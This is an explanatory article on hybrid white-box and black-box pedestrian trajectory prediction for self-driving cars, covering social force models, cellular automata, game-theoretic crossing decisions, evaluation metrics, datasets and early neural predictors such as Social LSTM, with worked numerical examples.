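# Hybrid white-box and black-box pedestrian models in autonomous driving

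## What must a self-driving car predict about pedestrians, and what do white-box and black-box mean?

Pedestrian trajectory prediction means forecasting where people on foot will be over the next few seconds, based on their recent positions and surroundings. Researchers have built predictors in two main ways. Expert models, called white-box because people can read how they work, consist of rules or equations written by people. For example, the social force model treats a pedestrian as a body that forces push and pull, and a cellular automaton moves pedestrians between the cells of a grid. A learned model is a neural network, a large function whose adjustable settings come from recorded trajectories. It is called black-box because its inner workings are hard to inspect.

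A hybrid or grey-box model combines an expert model and a neural network in one predictor. Korbmacher and Tordeux (2021), in *Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods*, judged neural networks more accurate than expert models over a few metres and seconds but hard to explain, so they thought combining the two was promising. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments*, reached a similar view after reviewing 64 articles on pedestrians moving among vehicles.

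### Why the forecast has to cover several seconds

In a self-driving car, prediction comes between perception and planning. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, describe a software stack in which sensors collect raw data, detection and recognition pick out the people in it, tracking links each person's detections into a path, and prediction extends that path into the future. The planner then uses the extended path to choose the car's speed and steering. They judge that tracking is enough for a car whose driver still watches the road, but that the car also needs prediction once the driver is allowed to look away.

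How far ahead a self-driving car must predict depends on how people drive. Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving*, recorded 74 hours of inner-city traffic in southern Germany from a car with a human driver. In one scene, a pedestrian crosses the road from left to right. The driver notices and starts to brake lightly 1.5 seconds into the recording. The pedestrian enters the car's driving corridor, a 3 m wide strip, at 2.6 seconds and leaves it at 4.5 seconds, when the time-to-collision (the car's distance divided by its speed) is 2.1 seconds. If the driver had kept a constant speed, it would have been 0.5 seconds.

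So the driver braked 1.1 seconds before the pedestrian entered the corridor and 3 seconds before they left it. Automatic emergency braking typically predicts 1 to 2 seconds ahead, which can be enough to avoid or soften an impact. But even a perfect one-second forecast, made when this driver touched the brake, would have shown the pedestrian still outside the corridor.

The scene is fairly typical. Across 2,238 crossings, Herman and colleagues found that the smallest time gap while the pedestrian was in the corridor had a median of 2.84 seconds, and only about a quarter of the gaps were below 2.1 seconds. They therefore call for a forecast of at least 3 seconds, and longer if the car is to drive naturally. The exact figure is probably specific to this dataset, because the traffic was all German and actors with loose instructions made about 40% of the recorded road crossings.

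Long forecasts are also uncertain, and a car that brakes for everyone who might conceivably step off the kerb would be unusable. Herman and colleagues therefore want the predictor to output probabilities and not just a path.

### The task, stated formally

*Pedestrian Behavior Prediction Using Deep Learning Methods for Urban Scenarios* (Zhang and Berger, 2023) sets out the usual formulation, which represents each person as a point (x, y) on the ground. The input is the person's position at time steps 1 to T_obs and any other available information about the scene. The output is the person's position at each later step up to T_pred. On the most common benchmark, a step lasts 0.4 seconds, and a model receives 8 steps (3.2 seconds) and predicts the next 12 (4.8 seconds).

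*Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025) represents the target of a probabilistic forecast as p(Y | X, C), the probability of a future path Y given the observed path X and the context C. The context may include a map, camera images or the movements of other people.

Many networks represent this probability as a bell-shaped distribution for each future step, which takes five numbers: two for its centre, two for its spread and one for the correlation between x and y. A single bell is often not enough. For example, a person standing at the kerb may cross or walk on along the pavement, and a bell fitted to both possibilities can be centred in the gutter, where the person is unlikely to go in either case. Zhang and Berger describe this as learning an implausible average behaviour. A distribution with several peaks, or a set of separate sample paths, avoids the problem but requires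 more computation and makes the network harder to train.

### How researchers score a forecast

Two distances dominate the literature. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true position over all predicted steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone. With ŷₜ for the predicted and yₜ for the true position at step t, out of T predicted steps:

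ADE = (‖ŷ₁ − y₁‖ + … + ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖) / T

FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

Suppose a model predicts that a pedestrian will walk straight along the pavement, through (1.0, 0.0), (2.0, 0.0) and (3.0, 0.0), in metres. The pedestrian actually turns towards the road after the first step and passes through (1.0, 0.0), (1.7, 0.4) and (2.4, 0.8). The errors are 0, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. ADE is (0 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.5 m and FDE is 1.0 m.

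An average can hide the prediction errors that matter most for a self-driving car. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, retrained a network so that large errors counted for more. The average displacement error (ADE) fell by only two centimetres, from 0.210 to 0.190 m, but the number of cases with an ADE above 1 m fell by 34.8%.

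When a model outputs several candidate paths, researchers usually score only the one closest to the true path. They call this best-of-N scoring, or minADE and minFDE, and N is often 20. If the model in the example had added a second path that turned towards the road and ended 0.1 m from the true endpoint, its best-of-two ADE would be 0.03 m, even if it had given that path very little probability. Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* that the bias grows with N, because more guesses make it likelier that one is close.

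Networks score a much lower error when they are judged on the best of several predicted paths than on a single path. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, scored five networks both ways. Trajectron++ had an ADE of about 0.27 m on its best of 20 paths and 0.555 m when it predicted only one. Its single-path error was the lowest of the five, but still slightly worse than the 0.52 m of a constant velocity model, which assumes that everyone keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction. A car on the road cannot pick the best of 20 paths, because it would have to know which path the pedestrian will actually take. Extra paths may even do harm. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) points out that one improbable path into the road can force the car to react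 to somebody who is staying on the pavement.

Log-likelihood scores the whole predicted distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, averaged over time steps and people. If the pedestrian steps into a square metre to which one model gave a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01, the scores are −0.69 and −4.61. Many papers flip the sign and report negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. If a network outputs only sample paths, the evaluator first has to smooth them into a distribution. The score has no unit that is easy to picture, which may be part of why ADE remains more popular.

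The two kinds of score can rank the same forecasts differently. Herman and colleagues built a toy scene in which a pedestrian near a zebra crossing has three possible futures, and compared a forecast that reproduced all three correctly with one that merged them into one. Averaged over each whole distribution, ADE was 3.22 for the correct forecast and 2.64 for the merged one, so the merged forecast scored better. This happened because a guess near the middle is, on average, not very far from any of the possible futures. Negative log-likelihood ranked the correct forecast first, with 2.13 against 6.29.

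The near-collision rate measures how often a model puts two people in nearly the same place at the same time. Definitions vary so much that a rate means little unless its definition is given. Suppose a model predicts the paths of three pedestrians over 12 steps, and two of them come within the threshold distance of each other for one step. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) counts the share of people who collide at least once, which gives two thirds. The formula in Finet and colleagues' review divides by all pairs and all steps, which gives one in 36. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2020) separates collisions with the neighbours' predicted positions from collisions with their actual positions. The choice of threshold also matters, and *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (2023) found that a distance-based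 count sometimes treats friends walking side by side as a collision.

None of these scores depends on where the car is, but Herman and colleagues proposed one that does. The model must predict whether the pedestrian will be inside the zone that the car is about to occupy. The score is the share of real incursions that the model catches at a fixed, tolerable rate of false alarms (2.5% for a one-second forecast, rising to 15% for four seconds). In the toy scene, this score did not penalize a forecast that was wrong only about the pavement. Few other papers report it, so comparisons between models mostly have to use the standard metrics.

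### The datasets

Five sets of recordings recur in work on hybrid models, and the important difference between them is whether they contain any vehicles.

| Dataset | Where the recordings come from | Who is in them |
|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | Five outdoor scenes, filmed from above | Pedestrians only |
| inD | Four intersections without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany, filmed by drone | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars, buses, trucks |
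| Argoverse 2 | Road traffic | Mainly vehicles, with some pedestrians |
| HBS | A shared-space street in Germany, filmed from above | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars |
| DUT | Shared space on a university campus in China, filmed from above | Pedestrians, cars |

A shared space is a street where pedestrians and vehicles mix with few signs, signals or markings, so people have to negotiate who goes first.

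ETH/UCY is the default benchmark, although it contains under an hour of video and, by Finet and colleagues' count, only 2,206 pedestrians. Leading models' errors on it often differ by only a few centimetres, and Finet and colleagues doubt that such rankings would hold under sensor noise. Good results on ETH/UCY also do not show that a model can predict how people behave in front of a car. inD has about 10 hours of recordings and 13,599 road users, of whom roughly 3,000 are pedestrians. Argoverse 2 has a forecasting competition, but Golchoubian and colleagues note that such benchmarks do not really report pedestrian results separately from vehicle results.

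### White, black and grey boxes

Whether a model is white-box or black-box depends on what its parameters represent. *Data-driven Modeling in Metrology* (Schneider, Krauss and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms for the science of measurement, and the definitions also work well for pedestrian models. The parameters of a white-box model stand for specific properties, such as a mass or a time, while those of a black-box model have no direct relationship to any known quantity. Grey-box models mix the two.

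An expert model of pedestrians has a handful of parameters, each with a stated meaning, such as the speed at which a person would like to walk or the size of a grid cell. The cell is usually 40 cm by 40 cm because one person takes up about that much space. AgentFormer, one of the networks that Uhlemann and colleagues tested, has over 6 million parameters, and another, Y-Net, has over 50 million. Nobody can say what any one of these parameters represents, or what the intermediate results in a network's calculation mean.

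A grey-box model in its plainest form is a sum. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026) models the forces on a car as

h_gray = h_phys + h_NN

where h_phys contains tyre and drivetrain equations with 16 physical parameters and h_NN is a small neural network. Addition is only the most common way to join the parts. *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching* (2026) allows the network and the physics to feed into one another as well. Even in the sum, how much a person can read off depends on proportions. If the network's term is small, the physics explains most of the output, and if it is large, the readable part may say little about what the model actually does.

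This distinction is separate from whether a model uses data. Researchers routinely calibrate expert models by choosing parameters so that the output fits recorded trajectories, and a parameter such as preferred walking speed keeps its meaning after calibration. Learning from data also does not always produce a black box. In *Efficient and Interpretable Traffic Destination Prediction using Explainable Boosting Machines*, Yousif and Müller (2024) learned a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so a person can plot and inspect each one. It predicted pedestrians' destinations competitively on inD but did only modestly on the first Argoverse dataset, where vehicles dominate. A clear meaning does not make a model correct, since a social force is clearly defined whether or not anything like it governs how people walk.

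Another option is to keep the black box and explain its predictions afterwards. For example, one might delete the approaching car from a network's input, observe that the predicted path no longer slows at the kerb, and conclude that the car was the reason it slowed. This experiment is useful, but its conclusion is a simplified account of the network, and *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) notes that such accounts approximate the decision process without characterising it exactly. A social force model does not need a separate account, because the repulsion from the car is a term in the equation that produced the path.

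Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models that are interpretable by design for serious decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, but the concern also applies to traffic. *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space* (2021) describes how a network can rely on a misleading correlation in its training data and still score well on the available data, which is hard to discover by testing alone.

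## How do expert models of walking work?

In the social force model, a pedestrian can be anywhere on the ground, and the model computes their acceleration. A cellular automaton divides the ground into a grid and computes the probability that the pedestrian steps from one cell into the next. Physicists built both to simulate crowds in walkways, buildings and evacuations. Researchers only later used them to predict one person's path for autonomous driving, and several of the models' limits in traffic come from their having been designed for crowds.

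### The social force model

The social force model dates from 1995, when the physicists Helbing and Molnár published *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*. They proposed that people walk as if forces were acting on them. Each force stands for a motivation, such as wanting to get somewhere or feeling uneasy close to a stranger. Helbing and Molnár thought a formula could describe this behavior because walking is routine, and people react to familiar situations almost automatically.

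The model adds up the forces to get the pedestrian's acceleration:

acceleration = driving force + repulsion from people + repulsion from obstacles + attraction + random fluctuation

The driving force pulls the pedestrian towards the velocity they would like to have:

F_drive = (v₀e − v) / τ

Here v₀ is the desired speed, e is the direction of the next corner on the shortest route to the destination, v is the current velocity and τ is the relaxation time. An undisturbed pedestrian closes about 63% of the gap between current and desired velocity in one relaxation time. Helbing and Molnár set τ to 0.5 seconds and noted that smaller values make people walk more aggressively. They drew desired speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.34 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.26 m/s.

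Repulsion from another person falls off exponentially with distance. In its simplest form it is

F_person = A · exp(−d/B) · n

where d is the distance between the two people, n is the direction pointing away from the other person, A is the strength and B is the range. Each additional B metres of distance reduces the force to 37% of its previous value. Johansson, Helbing and Shukla (2008), in *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment*, call this the circular form, and their version also allows for the width of the two bodies.

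In the more elaborate 1995 original, the lines of equal repulsion are ellipses that stretch ahead of the other person, over the ground they will cover in the next two seconds. Standing just in front of someone who is walking therefore counts as closer than standing just behind them.

Repulsion from walls and other obstacles also falls off exponentially with distance, but much more steeply. With Helbing and Molnár's values, the force is 50 m/s² at the wall and about 0.3 m/s² a metre away.

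People react less to what is behind them, so a further factor weights the forces by field of view. Helbing and Molnár used full weight inside a 200° field and half weight outside it. Johansson and colleagues used a smooth version,

w = λ + (1 − λ)(1 + cos φ)/2

where φ is the angle between the pedestrian's heading and the other person. The weight is 1 for somebody straight ahead and λ for somebody directly behind. Their recordings gave a λ of about 0.11, which means that people almost ignored whoever was behind them.

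The attraction term covers friends, street artists and shop windows, and it fades as interest declines. Helbing and Molnár left it out of their simulations. Later researchers added a more specific group force, because otherwise the model pushes friends apart as if they were strangers. *The walking behaviour of pedestrian social groups* (2010) analysed about 1,500 groups and found that they walk side by side when there is space. In denser crowds the line bends into a V, which makes conversation easier but slows the flow. The group force in *SFMGNet* (Hossain, Johora and colleagues, 2022) has two terms. One is proportional to the angle a pedestrian must turn to keep the others in view. The other pulls the pedestrian towards the group's centre when they are more than a set distance from it.

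In Helbing and Molnár's simulations, two opposing streams of people on a walkway formed lanes, although the model has no rule for forming them. At a narrow door, the two streams took turns passing through. Both behaviors occur in real crowds, which is good evidence that the model captures something about crowds. It is weaker evidence that the model captures the path of any one person, especially since the cellular automaton described below also produces lanes from quite different rules.

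### One step of the social force model

Suppose a pedestrian is walking at 1.0 m/s, would like to walk at 1.4 m/s and has a relaxation time of 0.5 s. Another person is standing 1.5 m straight ahead, and the repulsion has a strength of 2 m/s² and a range of 1 m. These numbers are only illustrative. The field-of-view weight is 1, and all the forces lie along one line, so no vectors are needed:

driving force = (1.4 − 1.0) / 0.5 = 0.80 m/s²

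repulsion = 2 · exp(−1.5/1) ≈ 0.45 m/s²

acceleration = 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 m/s²

Holding this acceleration for 0.4 s, the step length of the common benchmark, gives

distance moved = 1.0 · 0.4 + ½ · 0.35 · 0.4² ≈ 0.43 m

new speed = 1.0 + 0.35 · 0.4 ≈ 1.14 m/s

Each number can be explained. The pedestrian speeds up because they are walking more slowly than they would like, but the person ahead reduces the acceleration. Without that person, the pedestrian would have moved 0.46 m, which is 3 to 4 cm farther. At the next step, the gap is 1.07 m, the repulsion has grown to 0.68 m/s² and the driving force has shrunk to 0.52 m/s², so the pedestrian begins to slow down.

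With the values above, the simulated pedestrian walks straight through the person in front. The driving force on a halted pedestrian would be 1.4 / 0.5 = 2.8 m/s², but the repulsion can never exceed 2 m/s². Helbing and Molnár's own values are just as easy to read but produce very different behaviour. Their repulsion reaches 7 m/s² at zero distance and balances the driving force about 0.3 m from a standing person, so the pedestrian does not walk through them. At 1.5 m, however, the repulsion is only 0.05 m/s², so the pedestrian hardly reacts until the last moment.

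### Walking on a grid

The cellular automaton that Burstedde, Klauck and colleagues introduced in *Simulation of pedestrian dynamics using a 2-dimensional cellular automaton* (2001) moves pedestrians between 40 cm cells instead of computing forces or accelerations. Each cell holds at most one person. At every time step, all pedestrians simultaneously either stay where they are or move to one of the eight neighbouring cells. Since people walk at about 1.3 m/s on average, one step corresponds to roughly 0.3 seconds.

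The probability of moving to a particular cell is

p = N · M · D · S · (1 − n)

M comes from the pedestrian's matrix of preferences, a 3 × 3 table that encodes their usual direction and speed. S is the static floor field, a fixed map of how attractive each place is, with high values near an exit, for example. D is the dynamic floor field, a virtual trace that people leave as they walk, which spreads and fades over time. It makes pedestrians more likely to follow others without having to look further than the next cell. The occupancy n is 1 for a cell occupied by someone else, which rules that cell out, and N scales the probabilities to add up to 1.

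Suppose a pedestrian is heading east along a pavement. Somebody has stopped in the cell to the east. The cell to the north is next to the kerb, so its static value is low, and another person has recently walked through the cell to the south. With illustrative numbers, and zero preference for every other direction, the calculation is:

| Move | M | D | S | Free? | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
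| East | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| North | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| South | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Stay | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The eastern cell is blocked, so the pedestrian's most likely move is south, around the obstacle and away from the kerb. If the cell had been free, the pedestrian would have moved there with a probability of 0.6.

Suppose a random draw sends one pedestrian south, a move with a probability of 0.50, and a second pedestrian has chosen the same cell with a probability of 0.25. The automaton settles the conflict by another draw, weighted by the two probabilities. The first pedestrian gets the cell with probability 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25), or two times in three, and whoever loses the draw stays put. Anyone who moves then strengthens the trace in the cell they left.

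Pedestrians with so little foresight easily pile up behind an obstacle. Burstedde and colleagues therefore added a second mood, "unhappy", which a pedestrian enters after three blocked moves in a row. An unhappy pedestrian moves more randomly, which helps it get around the obstacle. With this addition, opposing streams in a simulated corridor formed lanes.

The grid's main advantage is speed. In a force model, every pedestrian may react to every other, so computation grows with the square of the number of people. A crowd of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs, and the program also has to check whether a wall separates each pair. In the automaton, computation grows only in proportion to the size of the grid. This matters a great deal when simulating a stadium evacuation, but probably much less for a car, since 20 pedestrians make only 190 pairs.

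Dividing space into cells makes the model less precise. If people's true positions are spread evenly within the cells, rounding each one to the centre of its cell creates an average error of about 15 cm before the model makes any prediction, which is more than the usual gap between leading networks on ETH/UCY. The model also represents speed coarsely. A pedestrian who wants to walk at 1.0 m/s has to alternate between moving at 1.33 m/s and standing still, and a diagonal step covers 57 cm in the same 0.3 seconds, or 1.9 m/s.

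However, the automaton produces probabilities directly, which a planner needs. Schadschneider argues in *Cellular Automaton Approach to Pedestrian Dynamics* that the randomness is justified because a modeller rarely knows everything about the people and the scene.

### Adding vehicles

A pedestrian who meets a car has to guess what the driver will do, and the driver has to guess back. Helbing and Molnár had reserved their forces for simple, standard situations and suggested decision models for complex ones. The game-theoretic social force model (GSFM) follows this division. Johora and Müller (2021), in *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces*, built it from three layers:

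- The planning layer finds each road user's shortest route around walls, trees and other fixed obstacles.
- The force layer moves everyone along their routes. It uses social forces for pedestrians and adds rules for cars, such as following the car in front or braking for somebody who has already stepped out.
- The game layer decides who goes first when a car and a pedestrian are on a collision course and both still have a choice.

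The game is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower then responds. The faster party leads, which in practice means the car. The driver can continue or slow down, while the pedestrian can continue, slow down or pass behind the car. Johora and Müller assumed that everyone wants to arrive safely and quickly, and they assigned these basic payoffs, with the driver's first in each pair:

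| | Pedestrian continues | Pedestrian slows down | Pedestrian passes behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car continues | −100, −100 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Car slows down | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The solution works backwards from the pedestrian's response. If the car continues, the pedestrian's best response is to pass behind it, and the driver gets a payoff of 2. If the car slows down, the pedestrian continues, and the driver gets 0. With the basic payoffs alone, the driver would therefore always continue and the car would go first.

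The model then adjusts the payoffs using six yes-or-no facts about the scene, including whether the other party is already moving slowly, whether the pedestrian is in a group and whether the driver has already given way fewer than three times. Suppose these adjustments raise the driver's payoff for slowing down from 0 to 3 and leave everything else unchanged. Slowing down then has a higher payoff than continuing, 3 versus 2, so the car gives way and the pedestrian crosses. The force layer carries out the decision. For example, a pedestrian who passes behind a moving car heads for where the car was half a second earlier.

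The game simplifies real encounters. If several pedestrians face one car, the driver considers only the nearest pedestrian and the total number, and all the pedestrians choose the same action. The game leaves out conflicts among pedestrians. *Investigating the Role of Pedestrian Groups in Shared Spaces through Simulation Modeling* (2022) describes a later version with 26 payoff parameters, up from 12 in the original. A person can still follow each decision, but has to take more parameter values on trust.

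A cellular automaton can include vehicles if each car occupies many cells. *A cellular automata approach for modelling pedestrian-vehicle mixed traffic flow* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) simulated a crowded pavement beside a two-lane one-way road, where pedestrians spill over into the nearer lane. A pedestrian takes up one 40 cm cell and a car takes up 5 by 12 cells, or 2 m by 4.8 m.

A floor field represents danger. Its value is 0 on the pavement, rises from 0.3 to 0.9 across the seven cells of the near lane, and is 1 in the far lane, which pedestrians may not enter. Pedestrians favour cells with low danger and free space ahead. They also receive a push towards the pavement equal to 1 divided by the time-to-collision with the car behind them.

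The effect of this push depends on the other terms. With Wang and colleagues' parameters, a pedestrian in the second cell of the lane with nobody in front has about a 38% probability of choosing to step back towards the pavement when the car is 10 seconds away, and 66% when it is half a second away. Pedestrians in the road carry out such a choice only 80% of the time, so even with the car half a second away, they step back only about half the time. Otherwise, the driver has to avoid the collision by braking or changing lanes, which drivers do after pedestrians move at each time step.

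This arrangement suits a model built to study traffic flow. In the simulations, the peak number of conflicts was more than three times higher at a speed limit of about 60 km/h than at about 30 km/h. However, Wang and colleagues checked the pedestrian part against the overall speed and flow of people in a corridor without cars, so their test is weak evidence that it can predict what one person will do in front of a car.

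### Calibration

To calibrate the social force model, Johansson and colleagues filmed pedestrians from above in Budapest and Stuttgart and tracked their heads. They simulated one pedestrian for 1.5 seconds while everyone else followed their recorded paths, and repeated this for every pedestrian and for several starting times. The error was the distance between the simulated and true end points, divided by the distance between the true start and end points. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the parameters with the lowest average error by repeatedly varying the best sets found so far. *Kinects and Human Kinetics* (2012) applied the same method to two walking experiments, with 424 calibration trajectories from one and 1,121 from the other.

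Johansson and colleagues compared several forms of repulsion, all with the field-of-view weight:

| Repulsion between pedestrians | Strength A | Range B | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.66 |
| Circular, distance only | 0.42 ± 0.26 | 1.65 ± 1.01 | 0.60 |
| Elliptical, with the other person's velocity | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 1.19 ± 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Elliptical, with the relative velocity | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 3.22 ± 0.67 | 0.39 |

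The circular force was barely better than no force. Using the relative velocity of the two people cut the error by about a third. Johansson and colleagues wrote that speed-dependent terms do not improve prediction much, which seems to conflict with their own figures. A later review, *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013), concluded that good performance requires a force that depends on velocity.

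These errors are not a good guide to performance in a car, for two reasons. Johansson and colleagues used each pedestrian's recorded end point as the goal and highest recorded speed as the desired speed, but this information is not available to a car in advance. They also averaged only the middle 30% of the errors to exclude unusual behaviour, but the pedestrians who behave unusually may matter most for a car.

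The uncertainties for the circular force are large because, in each video, a broad range of combinations of A and B fitted almost equally well. In the worked example, a strength of 2 m/s² with a range of 1 m gives a repulsion of about 0.45 m/s² at 1.5 m. A strength of 1 m/s² with a range of 1.86 m gives about the same repulsion, as does a strength of 4 m/s² with a range of 0.68 m. If the people in a recording mostly stay about 1.5 m apart, all three combinations will fit the data about equally well. At 0.5 m, though, they give 1.2, 0.8 and 1.9 m/s², so their predictions differ for close encounters, which the recording did not contain.

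Researchers have to break such ties with extra information. Johansson and colleagues chose parameters that worked well on all three of their videos. *Time-continuous microscopic pedestrian models* (Korbmacher, Nicolas and colleagues, 2023) describes a more formal method, which minimises the squared errors in position and velocity plus a penalty for moving the parameters away from reference values. The penalty produces a definite answer, but that answer depends on the reference values where the data don't determine the parameters.

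We can time how fast a person walks on an empty pavement, but we can't directly measure the strength of a social force, which weakens the claim that every parameter of a white-box model has a clear meaning. *Some Indications on how to Calibrate the Social Force Model* (2018) says that most of the model's parameters can't be measured directly, and that one parameter often affects several aspects of walking at once. A newcomer may not even know whether to raise or lower a value to get the desired effect. *Social Force Model parameter testing and optimization* (2020) examined published parameter sets for emergency evacuations, urged caution in setting parameters, and did not recommend a new standard set.

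Calibrating the game in GSFM is even harder because it requires many recorded encounters in which somebody had to give way, and Johora and Müller did not have enough. They set some thresholds by trial and error. They doubted that their values for the 12 payoff parameters would hold in other scenes, so they did not publish them. As a result, readers cannot recompute the original model's decisions from its published rules.

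### Known weaknesses

The driving force needs a destination. In simulations the modeller supplies it, but a car forecasting a real pedestrian's path has to estimate it. Cheng, Johora and colleagues estimated it from the pedestrian's last observed heading and average speed in *Trajectory Modelling in Shared Spaces* (2020). This assumes that people keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. If a person walking along the kerb is about to turn and cross, the driving force will still point along the pavement until the turn appears in the data, however good the model's repulsive forces are.

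Expert models also make pedestrians move too similarly. Cheng and colleagues found that GSFM's paths were straight and homogeneous, and they attributed this to its small set of behaviours and relatively fixed speeds. One remedy is to calibrate different kinds of pedestrians separately. *Sub-Goal Social Force Model for Collective Pedestrian Motion Under Vehicle Influence* (2021) describes a procedure that fits parameters to each person, groups people with similar parameters and then fits one set to each group. A car would still have to assign each new pedestrian to a group within a second or two. Some hybrid models instead use a neural network to estimate the parameters.

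The circular force does not depend on how fast people are moving, and it depends on heading only through the field-of-view weight. A pedestrian 1 m from a wall feels the same repulsion whether walking towards it or alongside it. Applied to vehicles, the same formula would make a parked car and one approaching at 50 km/h equally repulsive at 5 m. The original elliptical force accounts for the other person's velocity but not the pedestrian's own, so it only partly solves this problem.

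Other expert models replace distance with the time-to-collision τ, which they calculate by extending both people's current velocities in straight lines. Korbmacher and colleagues describe one in which a pedestrian avoids a cost of

E(τ) = A · exp(−τ/τ₀) / τᵖ, with p ≈ 2

Here A and τ₀ are constants of this model. When a collision is close, halving the time left before it roughly quadruples the cost. A parked car off to one side adds no cost, because the pedestrian is not going to hit it. The formula makes near misses too attractive, because the cost drops abruptly to zero as soon as the predicted paths miss each other.

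Adding up forces between pairs also causes problems. Two people standing one behind the other repel an approaching pedestrian more than one person does, even though walking around them takes hardly more effort. If two pedestrians meet exactly head-on, each force points straight back along the line between them, so nothing pushes either pedestrian sideways. Korbmacher and colleagues note that both eventually stop. Helbing and Molnár's random fluctuations can break the deadlock, but then pedestrians pass on the left or the right at random. This makes little difference in a crowd simulation, but on a narrow pavement it may send a pedestrian into the road.

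## How do neural networks predict where pedestrians will go?

A neural network predicts a path by turning recorded positions into long lists of numbers, combining those lists and turning the result back into positions. The designer chooses the order of the calculations but writes no rules about desired speed or repulsion. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers the calculations use.

### Social LSTM, step by step

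*Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (2025) treats Social LSTM, a network introduced by Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), as the start of deep learning for human trajectories. Newer models outperform it, but most still encode each pedestrian's past path, combine information about neighbours, decode future positions and learn from their errors.

The network encodes each track with an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step of 0.4 seconds, the LSTM computes a new list of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the pedestrian's latest position. In Social LSTM the hidden state has 128 numbers. Each pedestrian has their own hidden state, but the weights are the same for everyone, so the model can handle any number of people.

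An LSTM on its own would ignore everyone else. Alahi and colleagues therefore lay a grid around each pedestrian i and add up the hidden states of the neighbours in each cell, an operation they call social pooling:

H_i(cell) = sum of h_j over all neighbours j in that cell

If two people share a cell ahead and to the left, that cell holds the sum of their hidden states, h₁ + h₂, and the cell of a third person on the right holds h₃. The grid roughly records where people are, and its size stays the same however many there are. The LSTM receives a compressed version of the grid along with the next position. Each hidden state is meant to contain everything needed to predict a person's movement. *Generative Modeling of Multimodal Multi-Human Behavior* (2018) makes the stronger claim that having the neighbours' states implies "having knowledge of what other humans are thinking".

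To predict the next position, the network multiplies the hidden state by a 5 × 128 table of weights, which gives the five numbers that define a bell-shaped distribution. The program draws a position from this distribution, feeds it back in as if it were an observation, and repeats this until it has 12 future steps. An early mistake therefore carries over into every later step and into the neighbours' grids.

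Training lowers the negative log-likelihood of the recorded positions. For a round bell with spread σ whose centre lies a distance d from the true position, the penalty is

ln(2πσ²) + d²/(2σ²)

With d = 0.6 m and σ = 0.3 m, the penalty is −0.57 + 2.00 = 1.43. Moving the centre to 0.3 m from the true position lowers the penalty to −0.07. Widening the spread to 0.42 m instead lowers it to 1.12, so a less certain forecast also reduces the penalty when the centre is far off. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. It does this for everyone in the scene jointly, because pooling makes each person's forecast depend on the neighbours' hidden states.

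Alahi and colleagues designed even this network partly with an expert model. They chose settings such as the size of the grid by testing them on crowds that they had simulated with social forces.

Pooling cut the average error across the five ETH/UCY scenes from 0.44 to 0.27. Alahi and colleagues describe this as a mean squared error, so the figures are not comparable with the metres in later papers. A simpler version that pooled only the neighbours' positions, without their hidden states, reached 0.28, so most of the benefit came from where the neighbours were. The hidden states helped more in the crowded UCY university scene, where the error was 0.27 with them and 0.35 without.

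In one scene the network predicted that a pedestrian would stop to let another pass, although nobody had written a rule for giving way. In others it predicted a straight path for somebody who turned, or predicted that people would slow down earlier than they did. Pooling has done less well in later comparisons. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (Shi, 2026) reports an ADE of 0.72 m for Social LSTM and 0.69 m for an ordinary LSTM that works with displacements and ignores the neighbours.

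### From pooling to attention

A grid counts nearby people as relevant and leaves out everyone beyond its edge. *Social Attention* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) gives the example of two people at opposite ends of a long hallway. If one starts to run, the other will adjust their path well before the runner comes close. Someone standing still nearby may not matter.

Their network considers everyone in the scene and learns how much weight to give each person. It keeps one hidden state h for the pedestrian's own movement and another, h_j, for their position relative to each neighbour j. Two tables of learned weights, W₁ and W₂, convert these into lists of equal length d, and the network measures how well the lists match:

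s_j = (m / √d) · (W₁h · W₂h_j)

The dot between the brackets' two lists means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, and m is the number of neighbours. The attention scores are then

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_m))

The attention scores are all positive and add up to 1. The network multiplies each h_j by its score, adds up the results and passes the sum to the decoder.

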